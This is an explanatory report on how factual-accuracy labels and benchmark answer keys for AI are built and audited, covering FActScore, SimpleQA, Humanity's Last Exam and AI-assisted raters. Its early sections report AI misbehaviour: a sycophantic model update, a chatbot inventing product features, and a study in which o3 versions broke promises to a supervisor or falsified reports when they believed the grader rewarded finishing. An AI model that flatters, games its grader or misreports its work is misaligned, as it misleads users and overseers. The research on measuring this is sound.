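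User ratings misled OpenAI a second time when it decided to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But automatic tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the users' positive response, and later said this was "the wrong call". The users in the trial shared the preferences behind the new reward, so their approval was a poor check on that reward.

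The company called its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes, which included newer training data and the use of memories from past chats. The people giving the thumbs ratings were also customers reacting to answers about their own lives. A paid rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question has less reason to enjoy flattery. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference, but accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

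*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to show how satisfaction can rise while users do worse. A chatbot advised shoppers who couldn't see which features each product had. An AI model played the shoppers and supplied the ratings. When it rated each conversation immediately, satisfaction climbed throughout training, but the value of the purchases fell below zero, so shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. One trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, though neither did.

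When the simulated shopper learned how the purchase had turned out before giving a rating, satisfaction and value rose together. In a later study with real people, chatbots trained this way also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction. The method suits advice whose consequences someone can observe or simulate. It helps less with false claims such as that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, because someone who reads that may never find out it is wrong.

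### Learning what the grader rewards

A model may pick up a confident tone simply by producing more of whatever scored well, without any idea of what a rater is. More recently, researchers have asked whether models also learn to work out what is being rewarded and act on it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models while hiding that it did so, as a test for auditors. Whether ordinary training has the same result remains an open question.

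*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure "reward-seeking", which is behaviour that depends on what a model believes the grader rewards. The "grader" is whatever scores or monitors the model's outputs. Reward-seeking is difficult to measure because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's wishes behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

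The team therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The documents for the second copy swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish without it.

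Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The late version broke a promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, had a similar result.

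The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also describes tests with conflicts over harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. This counts against the idea that later versions were just better at absorbing documents. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have had other effects on the models.

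No human raters took part in this work. The grader in the documents was an automatic program that scored code, so the results don't measure how often models exploit people's weakness for a confident tone. But a reward model trained on human raters' labels is also a grader under the team's definition. If a model had learned to track graders in general, it might adapt to raters' habits too, for example by checking its facts when it expects raters to look them up and bluffing when it doesn't. Correcting the raters' mistakes would then help less than if the model had only picked up a confident tone, because its accuracy would still depend on whether it expected a check.

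In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers said that the method could probably also measure sycophancy, but that the team had not explored such uses much. To apply it to factual accuracy, researchers could train one copy of a model on documents about raters who look up every claim and another on documents about raters who judge by tone. If the two copies then gave false answers at different rates, that would show that the model's accuracy depended on its beliefs about raters.

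## How are labels for factual accuracy made and audited?

Most answers mix true and false statements, so a rater who looks up every claim can't label a whole answer at once. Developers who want accuracy labels divide the work into steps, and each step can put wrong labels into the data.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose a model writes: "The Great Wall of China, which is visible from the Moon, is about 21,000 kilometres long. Builders under the Ming dynasty raised most of what survives today, and no structure on Earth is more impressive."

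The developer first has to choose this answer from the many the model has written. A random sample of users' questions shows how often the model is wrong in ordinary use. If the developer picks questions whose answers are easy to look up, the model will probably seem more accurate than it is.

Next, someone splits the answer into single claims: the wall is visible from the Moon, the wall is about 21,000 kilometres long, most of the surviving wall dates from the Ming dynasty, and no structure is more impressive. A common error is to write a claim that makes no sense alone, such as "It is about 21,000 kilometres long". The claim about the Moon is also easy to miss because it sits in a subordinate clause, and a claim that nobody lists gets no label.

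The developer then decides which sources count as evidence. A list that is too narrow will make true claims look unsupported, while one that is too wide will include travel sites that repeat the story about the Moon. Raters searching these sources may stop at the first page that agrees with the claim, especially if they are short of time.

With four labels to choose from, each claim in this answer gets a different one. The claim about the Moon is false, the one about the Ming dynasty is true, and the last is an opinion, so it is not checkable. The claim about the wall's length is disputed, because sources that count the walls of every dynasty give about 21,000 kilometres and those that count only the Ming wall give less than 9,000. If the form offers only "true" and "false", raters have to pick one way of counting, and nobody will see that they did. Raters may also mark a claim "false" only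 because they couldn't find a source for it.

A second rater then labels the claims without seeing the first rater's labels. The two may still make the same mistake if they use the same search engine and find the same page. Where their labels differ, an adjudicator reads the evidence both raters recorded before deciding, because a decision based only on the labels would just add a third opinion.

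Finally, an auditor with more time and better sources than the raters had checks a sample of the finished labels. The most common mistake is to check only the claims on which raters disagreed.

### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) is one of the best-documented examples of factual accuracy labelling. The researchers asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity AI to each write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure. They chose biographies because these contain specific claims and few opinions.

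InstructGPT first split each biography into claims, and people then revised the results. They split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Biographies averaged between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the system. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Raters would have to fail all of those sentences under the AIS standard, which requires a source to support everything in a sentence.

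Other people then labelled the claims. They were freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills, passed a two-hour qualification test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. They labelled each claim "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant", using only English Wikipedia. The work cost about $4 per biography. The FActScore is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. It was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity AI.

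The label "not supported" also covers claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention, so a claim with that label may still be true. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people, searched the whole web for them, and found that three were true. One was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which was listed on Google Books but missing from Wikipedia.

Two freelancers independently labelled the same 10% of the data. They agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity AI. If each used the three labels in the overall proportions, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. This agreement is far higher than that among raters who chose the better of two answers for OpenAI or Anthropic. Narrow questions, a fixed source and experienced fact-checkers probably all helped.

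When the two freelancers disagreed, only 21% of cases were plain mistakes. In about 70%, Min and colleagues thought either label was defensible. For example, one claim said Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of the Wikipedia article calls him one, but he had only commercialised the metal detector he was known for, which already existed. In other cases, Wikipedia contradicted itself or a freelancer had confused two people with similar names.

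These cases conflict with the score's assumption that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim. The method also assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself and that every claim matters equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

Counting every claim equally makes the score depend on how someone splits the text into claims. One sentence said that the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared in three named television programmes, but Wikipedia supported only one. The sentence was split into eight claims, including that ASAP is a TV show and what its initials stand for. Four of the eight were supported, so the sentence scored 50%. With only the three appearances as claims, it would have scored 33%. A model could therefore raise its score by adding obvious statements, and leaving out important facts would not lower it.

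### When a machine disagrees with a rater

Because human checking was expensive, Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers, which retrieved passages from Wikipedia and had a language model judge each claim. For each of the three systems, the best checker's score came within two percentage points of the human score.

A score can be nearly right even if many of the labels behind it are wrong, because claims that the program wrongly passes cancel out claims that it wrongly fails. Random labels would have given InstructGPT a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from the human figure. ChatGPT labeled individual claims most accurately, but most of its errors were passing unsupported claims, so it often overestimated the overall score. Cancelling errors do little harm if a developer only wants to compare two models, but they matter more if the developer trains a model on the individual labels.

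The 2024 Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) replaced Wikipedia with a search engine. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE splits a long answer into individual facts and checks them using Google Search and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. Searching the web lets SAFE check recent events and facts missing from Wikipedia, but also exposes it to unreliable pages.

*FactAlign* (2024) ran the same procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google. The correlation between the two versions was 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones, and *FactAlign* concludes that the change made very little difference. But these correlations compare only the totals for each answer, so they don't show whether the two versions rejected the same claims.

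The choice of source also determines who seems to be wrong when a machine and a rater disagree. Suppose a developer uses a program like SAFE to relabel the FActScore claims and asks an adjudicator to settle the disagreements by searching the web. A freelancer has marked the claim about Wardere's memoir "not supported" because Wikipedia doesn't mention the book. The program finds the book on Google and marks the claim "supported". The adjudicator finds it too and records a human error, although the freelancer followed the instructions.

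To be fair to raters, the adjudicator has to answer the question the raters were asked, using only the sources they were allowed to use. If the developer also wants to know whether the claim is true, the adjudicator can record that separately, which would show whether the rater made a mistake or the instructions produced a misleading label. The adjudicator shouldn't have helped build the machine or know which label came from it.

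Even a fair adjudicator can't measure accuracy by reviewing only disagreements. Suppose a rater and a program label 100 claims true or false and agree on 80, and the program is right on 15 of the 20 they disagree on. If all 80 shared labels are correct, the program is 95% accurate and the rater 85%. If 16 of the 80 are wrong, the program is 79% accurate and the rater 69%. The program is ten points ahead in both cases, but the developer can't tell whether the labels are accurate enough to use.

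### SimpleQA: two matching answers

A developer can avoid splitting answers into claims by asking only questions with one short answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions from OpenAI, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One of the questions is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

Raters had to write questions with a single answer, so they couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, only in which city or at which company. The answer could not change over time, and a web page had to support it. OpenAI also wanted hard questions, so each rater compared four answers from its models with the correct one and continued with the question only if at least one of the four was wrong. A ChatGPT-based program looked for broken rules and sent faulty questions back.

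A second rater then answered each question without seeing the first rater's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the second rater considered the answer indisputable and permanent. The raters' sources also had to come from at least two websites.

Agreement between two raters is stronger evidence of a correct answer when the answer is a name or a date than when it is true or false. Suppose each rater is wrong 10% of the time, independently. On a true-or-false question, both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%, and their answers match in either case. About 1.2% of matching answers are therefore wrong, or 0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01). When the answer is a name or a date, two raters who are both wrong will usually give different answers. If only one in 20 such pairs matches by chance, the error rate among matching answers falls to about 0.06%.

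Matching doesn't help when both raters find the same wrong page. If this happens on 2% of the questions, and the raters' errors on the rest are independent as before, about 2.5% of the questions that OpenAI keeps will have wrong answers. The share rises because the matching rule discards many good questions but keeps every one with a misleading page. Requiring two websites helps only if neither copied the other. For about 3,500 of SimpleQA's questions, one of the sources was Wikipedia, which many other sites repeat.

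To check the finished set, OpenAI gave 1,000 random questions to a third rater. A ChatGPT-based grader marked 944 of the answers as matching the answer key and 56 as wrong. Wei and colleagues then examined the 56 by hand:

| What had gone wrong | Questions |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The third rater's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The third rater contradicted their own source | 6 |
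| The question or its answer key was faulty | 28 |

Based on the last row, they estimate that about 3% of the set is faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between cities without saying whether to drive or fly. In other cases, reputable sites disagreed. Two, for example, gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. A question about John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had two correct answers because an exhibition had shown the car in both 2014 and 2015.

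The 3% estimate assumes that the other 944 answers were correct. But if all three raters took the same wrong date from one page, their answer would be counted among those 944. The estimate is therefore best read as covering only the faults that a third rater could expose.

### What Google removed from SimpleQA

A year later, researchers at Google went through the questions again. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000:

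| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 |
| The source's publisher restricts use by AI companies | 809 |
| Too many questions on the same topic or with the same type of answer | 637 |
| Ambiguous, or sources disagreed | 145 |
| Too easy | 73 |

Only the 145 questions in the fifth row were removed because of doubts about the answer, so the removals don't show that three-quarters of SimpleQA was faulty. Those 145 were 12% of the 1,218 questions left before that step, four times OpenAI's estimate of 3%. Haas and colleagues also corrected some answers instead of removing the questions.

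The two figures measure different things, because sources can disagree about a question even if the answer key is right. Haas and colleagues also selected the 1,218 questions by favouring those that three leading models all got wrong. This selects for bad answer keys, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key and m the share of properly keyed questions that a model really gets wrong. If the model never happens to give the wrong answer in the key, then

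share of apparent failures caused by the key = e / (e + (1 − e)m).

If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong (e = 3%), key errors cause 6% of the apparent failures of a model whose true failure rate is 50%. That share rises to 24% for a model that truly fails 10% of questions, and to 61% for one that fails 2%, so the same key becomes less useful as models improve. OpenAI's rule requiring at least one wrong answer from its models probably had a similar effect, because the rater judged those answers against the key they had just written.

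The near-duplicates in SimpleQA included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Two raters could answer all of them correctly, so comparing their answers would never reveal the problem. But a model that knows little about Colombian towns loses nearly three points for that one gap in its knowledge. Haas and colleagues suspect that incentives led raters to write the same question repeatedly, but they can't confirm it because OpenAI did not publish which rater wrote which question.

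They also found links that were dead or irrelevant, including one to an NFT, a kind of digital collectible. A rule that counts websites can't detect this, so someone has to open the links.

The new key also allows a margin of error for some numbers. OpenAI's grader required a number to match the key to the last significant figure. When a model answered that 8,333 United Nations volunteers had served in 2019, the grader marked it wrong because the key gave 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. In general, small whole numbers still have to be exact, medium-sized quantities can be off by about 1%, and large ones by about 5%.

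Some of these ranges are generous. For a question about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the new key accepts answers that are more than 100,000 too low. The change in how the key treats numbers raised the combined score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which takes account of both right answers and wrong guesses, from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions. That increase is more than half the size of Gemini's 3.3-point lead over another leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5, on the final set.

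Haas and colleagues looked for faults in the grader by having it mark each answer ten times, then reading the cases where its marks varied most. They found that it was inconsistent on hedged answers and extra details, and rewrote the instructions to cover both. But a grader that makes the same mistake all ten times would look perfectly reliable, just as a rater who always prefers the longer answer looks reliable when judging repeated items.

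Newer tests have kept many of the same rules. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes questions whose answers don't change, requires Wikipedia to support every answer, and keeps only questions that are difficult for models. Its answer key could therefore have the same selection effect.

### Answer keys written by experts

Raters can look up when a town was founded, but they can't judge answers about advanced chemistry, so developers rely on experts to write both the questions and the answers for subjects like that. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known test that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI built this way. The test has 2,500 difficult questions, and the organisers offered prizes for good ones.

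Question writers first had to show that leading AI models got their question wrong. Reviewers then judged the questions in two rounds, but did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. After the test came out, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse had checked 321 text-only questions using one of its own agents and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

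*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), an online forum post about the audit, quotes several disputed questions. One asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases omit it. A question can easily become this contrived when its author has to keep changing it until every model fails.

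Another question was how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the pharmacy standard as applying that limit only to vials, and concluded that an ampoule should be used immediately. They traced the likely source of the mistake to a slide on a California pharmacy website. AI research tools often found the same slide and gave the same answer, so their agreement with the official answer would have made a wrong answer look confirmed.

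The evidence is weaker for a third question, about whether adult snakeflies have been recorded feeding on nectar. The official answer is that they have. FutureHouse found no good source for this, but acknowledged that someone might have recorded it once somewhere hard to search. The answer therefore lacks support but has not been shown to be false.

FutureHouse puts its figure at 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points. If it checked every text-only question in these subjects, as Ríos reports, there was no sampling error to measure. The larger uncertainty is whether its experts and software judged each answer correctly. The company also has an interest in showing that its agent can find mistakes reviewers missed, although the quoted examples are specific enough for others to check.

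The organisers responded in a September 2025 revision of their paper. They had commissioned a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule that Phan and colleagues consider close to FutureHouse's approach. They argue that this much disagreement is normal for difficult material and also occurs among doctors.

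The rule for flagging an answer can change the result a lot. Suppose 15% of the answers are wrong, and each reviewer catches 80% of those but also objects to 10% of the correct ones. A single reviewer will flag 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.1, or 20.5%, of the answers, which overstates the error rate. If two independent reviewers both have to object, only 10.5% are flagged, which understates it.

The organisers' defence is only partly convincing, because the instructions for this test required each question to have one objectively correct answer. Doctors may reasonably disagree about how to treat a patient, but if experts can't agree on the answer to a question after studying it, the question fails that requirement, even if the answer happens to be right.

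Both sides' work led to corrections. FutureHouse published a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that its experts and software had validated. In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba released *HLE-Verified*, a systematic revision of the test.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

The strongest models can now find mistakes in experts' own calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a leading expert in its subject about a day or less. Most answers are numbers that nobody could guess, so a program can check them against the answer key without judging a written argument.

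At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have gotten several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. The experts corrected them, and in all these cases the model's answer was right. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

The formula for apparent failures predicts this result. Once a model solves nearly every problem, most of its apparent mistakes will be errors in the answer key. Training the model on the original key would have penalised it for correct answers where the key was wrong.

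The result is also more convincing than those of many audits because of how the disputes ended. The people who conceded the mistakes had written the solutions themselves, so they had reason to defend their work. They could also redo the calculation instead of weighing one source against another.

Astra failed only one problem, which was to find the equation behind a given curve. No other model solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution involves some play on the terms in the question. After the final runs, they also found that two other problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they changed the answer key to accept every convention that a model had used. A correct answer that followed another convention could still be marked wrong, and anyone testing a new model on these problems would have to check for that.

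Disagreements between the model and the answer key could only reveal mistakes that the two did not share. Unrelated errors would almost never produce the same long number, but an error from a common source could. Many contributors adapted their problem from a calculation in one of their recent papers, which models with web access could also find. If the paper contained an error, the expert and the model might both repeat it. Some experts had also used AI tools to help solve their problems, which could also lead the key and the model to share a mistake.

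### Estimating how many labels are wrong

To measure the error rate of a whole set of labels, a developer can draw a random sample and check every label in it, including those that nobody has questioned. If the auditor finds k wrong labels among n, the estimate is p = k/n, and a rough 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

OpenAI found faults in 28 of the 1,000 SimpleQA questions it checked, which gives an estimated fault rate of 2.8% with a standard error of about 0.52 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 1.8% to 3.8%, or roughly 80 to 165 of the full set of 4,326 questions. This interval accounts only for sampling error, not for faults the third rater may have missed.

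The formula works badly when the auditor finds only a few errors. For the three true claims among 30 that Wikipedia did not support, it gives an interval from −1% to 21%, even though a share cannot be negative. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives 3% to 26%. If an auditor finds no errors in n labels, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, so 100 clean labels are compatible with an error rate of 3%.

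Claims from the same answer also give an auditor less information than claims from different answers. A biography that confuses two people with the same name will contain many false claims for one reason. Suppose an auditor checks 30 claims from each of 30 biographies, and the correlation between errors in the same biography is 0.1. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times what it would be with independent claims, so the 900 claims give about as much information as 230 claims from separate biographies.

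Auditors make mistakes too. If an auditor catches a share s of the wrong labels and wrongly rejects a share f of the correct ones, the true error rate e can be recovered from the rate at which the auditor rejects labels:

e = (rejection rate − f) / (s − f).

For the reviewers in the earlier example, who rejected 20.5% of answers, this gives (0.205 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 15%, the correct figure. The developer can estimate s and f by giving auditors items with known answers, provided those items are as difficult as the rest.

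An audit that checks only disputed items misses every error the raters agreed on, and no formula can correct for that. In the earlier example where one question in five touched on a common misconception, the majority vote of three raters was wrong on 20% of all items, usually unanimously. An auditor who checked every disputed item without mistakes would find errors on 5.4% of all items and miss the other 14.6%, nearly three-quarters of the wrong labels.

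The developer might then report that every disagreement had been resolved. Agreement in the final data would be perfect, but about one label in seven would still be false.

A better plan is to sample both groups and weight the results by size. In this example, raters are unanimous on 83.2% of items and split on 16.8%. Suppose an auditor checks 200 items from each group and finds 35 wrong majority labels among the unanimous items and 65 among the split ones. The estimated error rate is

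0.832 × 35/200 + 0.168 × 65/200 = 20%.

Dividing the total number of errors by 400 would give 25%, because the sample over-represents split items. But sampling both groups equally lets the auditor correct more labels for the same effort, since a random sample of 400 would contain about 80 wrong labels instead of 100.

The audit will find errors that all the raters made only if the auditor has information they lacked. In the ampoule case, a web search was not enough because it led to the misleading slide, so someone had to read the pharmacy standard itself.

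## Does help from AI make raters more accurate?

Someone had to read the pharmacy standard to find the mistake about ampoules, and most raters have little time for this. AI models can search and read much faster, so developers have tried giving raters an AI assistant. The main danger is over-reliance, where raters follow the assistant's judgement when it is wrong.

### Dividing the work by confidence

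Google DeepMind tested such an assistant on factual accuracy. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers left out any sentence that at least one rater thought needed no checking.

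The researchers tested 475 raters from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, and had not selected them for skill at fact-checking. In the first round, the raters researched the sentences online without help from AI.

The AI rater was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. Verdicts with higher confidence were more often correct, but a mistake that the model repeats in every run would also get a confidence of 100%.

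Individual raters matched the gold labels on 75.1% of sentences, their majority vote on 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%), and the AI on 87.7%. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote on the other 280 sentences. On those, the raters scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%, so combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The gain is small because the 280 sentences are only 15% of the set, and 0.15 × 10.8 is about 1.6 percentage points. Splitting the work this way also misses mistakes the AI makes confidently. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, of which 111 were among the 280 sentences and the other 125 were never shown to a person. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

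### Quotations helped and verdicts misled

The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for the AI itself. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI's help, and the other nine each saw different parts of its output.

| Help shown | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
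|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the rest of its row and the AI's own accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but they lost most of that benefit by following it when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score did not prevent this. Raters who saw the verdict with only a confidence score also did significantly worse on the sentences the AI got wrong, even though the score on those sentences was never above 62% and the screen warned that the verdict could be wrong. When raters saw the verdict alone, the decline was too small to rule out chance.

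When the AI gives a verdict, a rater can accept it without judging anything, and the AI's reasoning provides an argument for doing so. When it gives quotations instead, the rater still has to reach a verdict, which Jain and colleagues think makes people analyse the evidence. The time raters took fits this explanation. Every kind of help slowed them down, and search results alone slowed them the most, but quotations also added a lot of time. Another possible explanation is that the AI often found the right page but misread it, so its quotations were useful even when its verdict was wrong. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

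One group saw two AI-written arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. These raters scored 64.9%, no better than those without help. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

A bonus for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance on the AI either. In a further test, the researchers offered raters an extra hour's pay if they reached at least 80% accuracy. Unassisted raters then did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters.

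The benefit of quotations is less certain than the table suggests. Its p-value is 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with none. If no kind of help had any effect, nine independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value that low about 19% of the time.

The researchers then collected more ratings with search results and quotations to take majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. However, people who had already taken part could join this round, so some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice.

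### The benefit fades with practice

A third round makes that explanation more likely. By then the raters had more experience, and individuals working without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining the raters' majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy when raters had no help and 90.5% when they had quotations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

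Once raters had practice, some of the AI's help began to make them less accurate. On the 280 hard sentences, they scored 74.1% alone and 70.0% when they saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters therefore needs to test it again once those raters have learned the job.

### Scoring people and AI against people's labels

All these percentages measure agreement with three trained raters. If those raters got a sentence wrong and the AI got it right, the AI's answer counted as wrong, while an ordinary rater who made the same mistake got credit.

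This could even reverse the result on the 280 hard sentences, where people matched the gold label on only about 30 more sentences than the AI did. Suppose the gold label is wrong on one in five of the 280, or 56 sentences, and that the AI is right on 70% of those 56 and people on 30%. People would then match the faulty labels on about 22 more sentences than the AI. If the labels were corrected, the AI would lead by about 22 on those 56 sentences instead, and overall it would be right on about 15 more of the 280 than people.

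These error rates are invented. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the gold labels and found them very accurate, but they don't give an error rate. The AI had also learned from fact-checks written by people, so it might make some of the same mistakes as the gold raters, and those mistakes would be scored as correct.

An audit could start with the 125 sentences where the AI confidently disagreed with the gold label. Experts resolved the disputed physics problems in a similar way and found that the model had been right. The audit would also need a random sample of the other sentences, to catch mistakes that the AI and the gold labels share.

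### CriticGPT: finding bugs in code

OpenAI had earlier given its own raters an assistant that criticises answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this model, CriticGPT, which belonged to the GPT-4 family and is now long out of date. CriticGPT read a question and an answer, usually computer code, and wrote comments on particular passages.

OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so that the errors would be known in advance. It asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used their ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

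For comparison, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. Raters preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own errors. The 63% figure is a better guide to ordinary work because CriticGPT was trained mainly on inserted bugs.

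CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques reported more of the real problems than contractors working alone, and fewer nonexistent ones than CriticGPT. But they covered the serious problems no better than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms.

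OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

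This comparison probably overstates the critic's effect on raters. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% is not described as limited in this way. The answers also had no gold labels, so contractors may have accepted some problems the critic had invented.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on labels made with the critic's help, because a full comparison would have been expensive. They warn that a critic could remove some human biases while adding consistent ones of its own.

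### One adviser or two

CriticGPT gave raters a single opinion. In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person decides between them. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people in earlier experiments judged less accurately with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than they did with a debate. When the adviser was a person, many errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

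The experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) recorded what people believed before they heard any arguments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished higher. When weaker AI models replaced the human judges, debate sometimes helped and sometimes reduced accuracy.

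DeepMind's raters did not benefit from seeing both sides, but this was a crude version of debate. The model had not been trained to argue for a given side, and neither output was written in response to the other.

Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four simulated contests in which debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using methods of this kind in production.

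### Correcting an AI's label

A cheaper way to help raters is to show them the AI's label and ask them to correct it. The 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government programme for testing search systems, tried this for judging whether a cited passage supports an answer. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the corrected labels with labels made from scratch.

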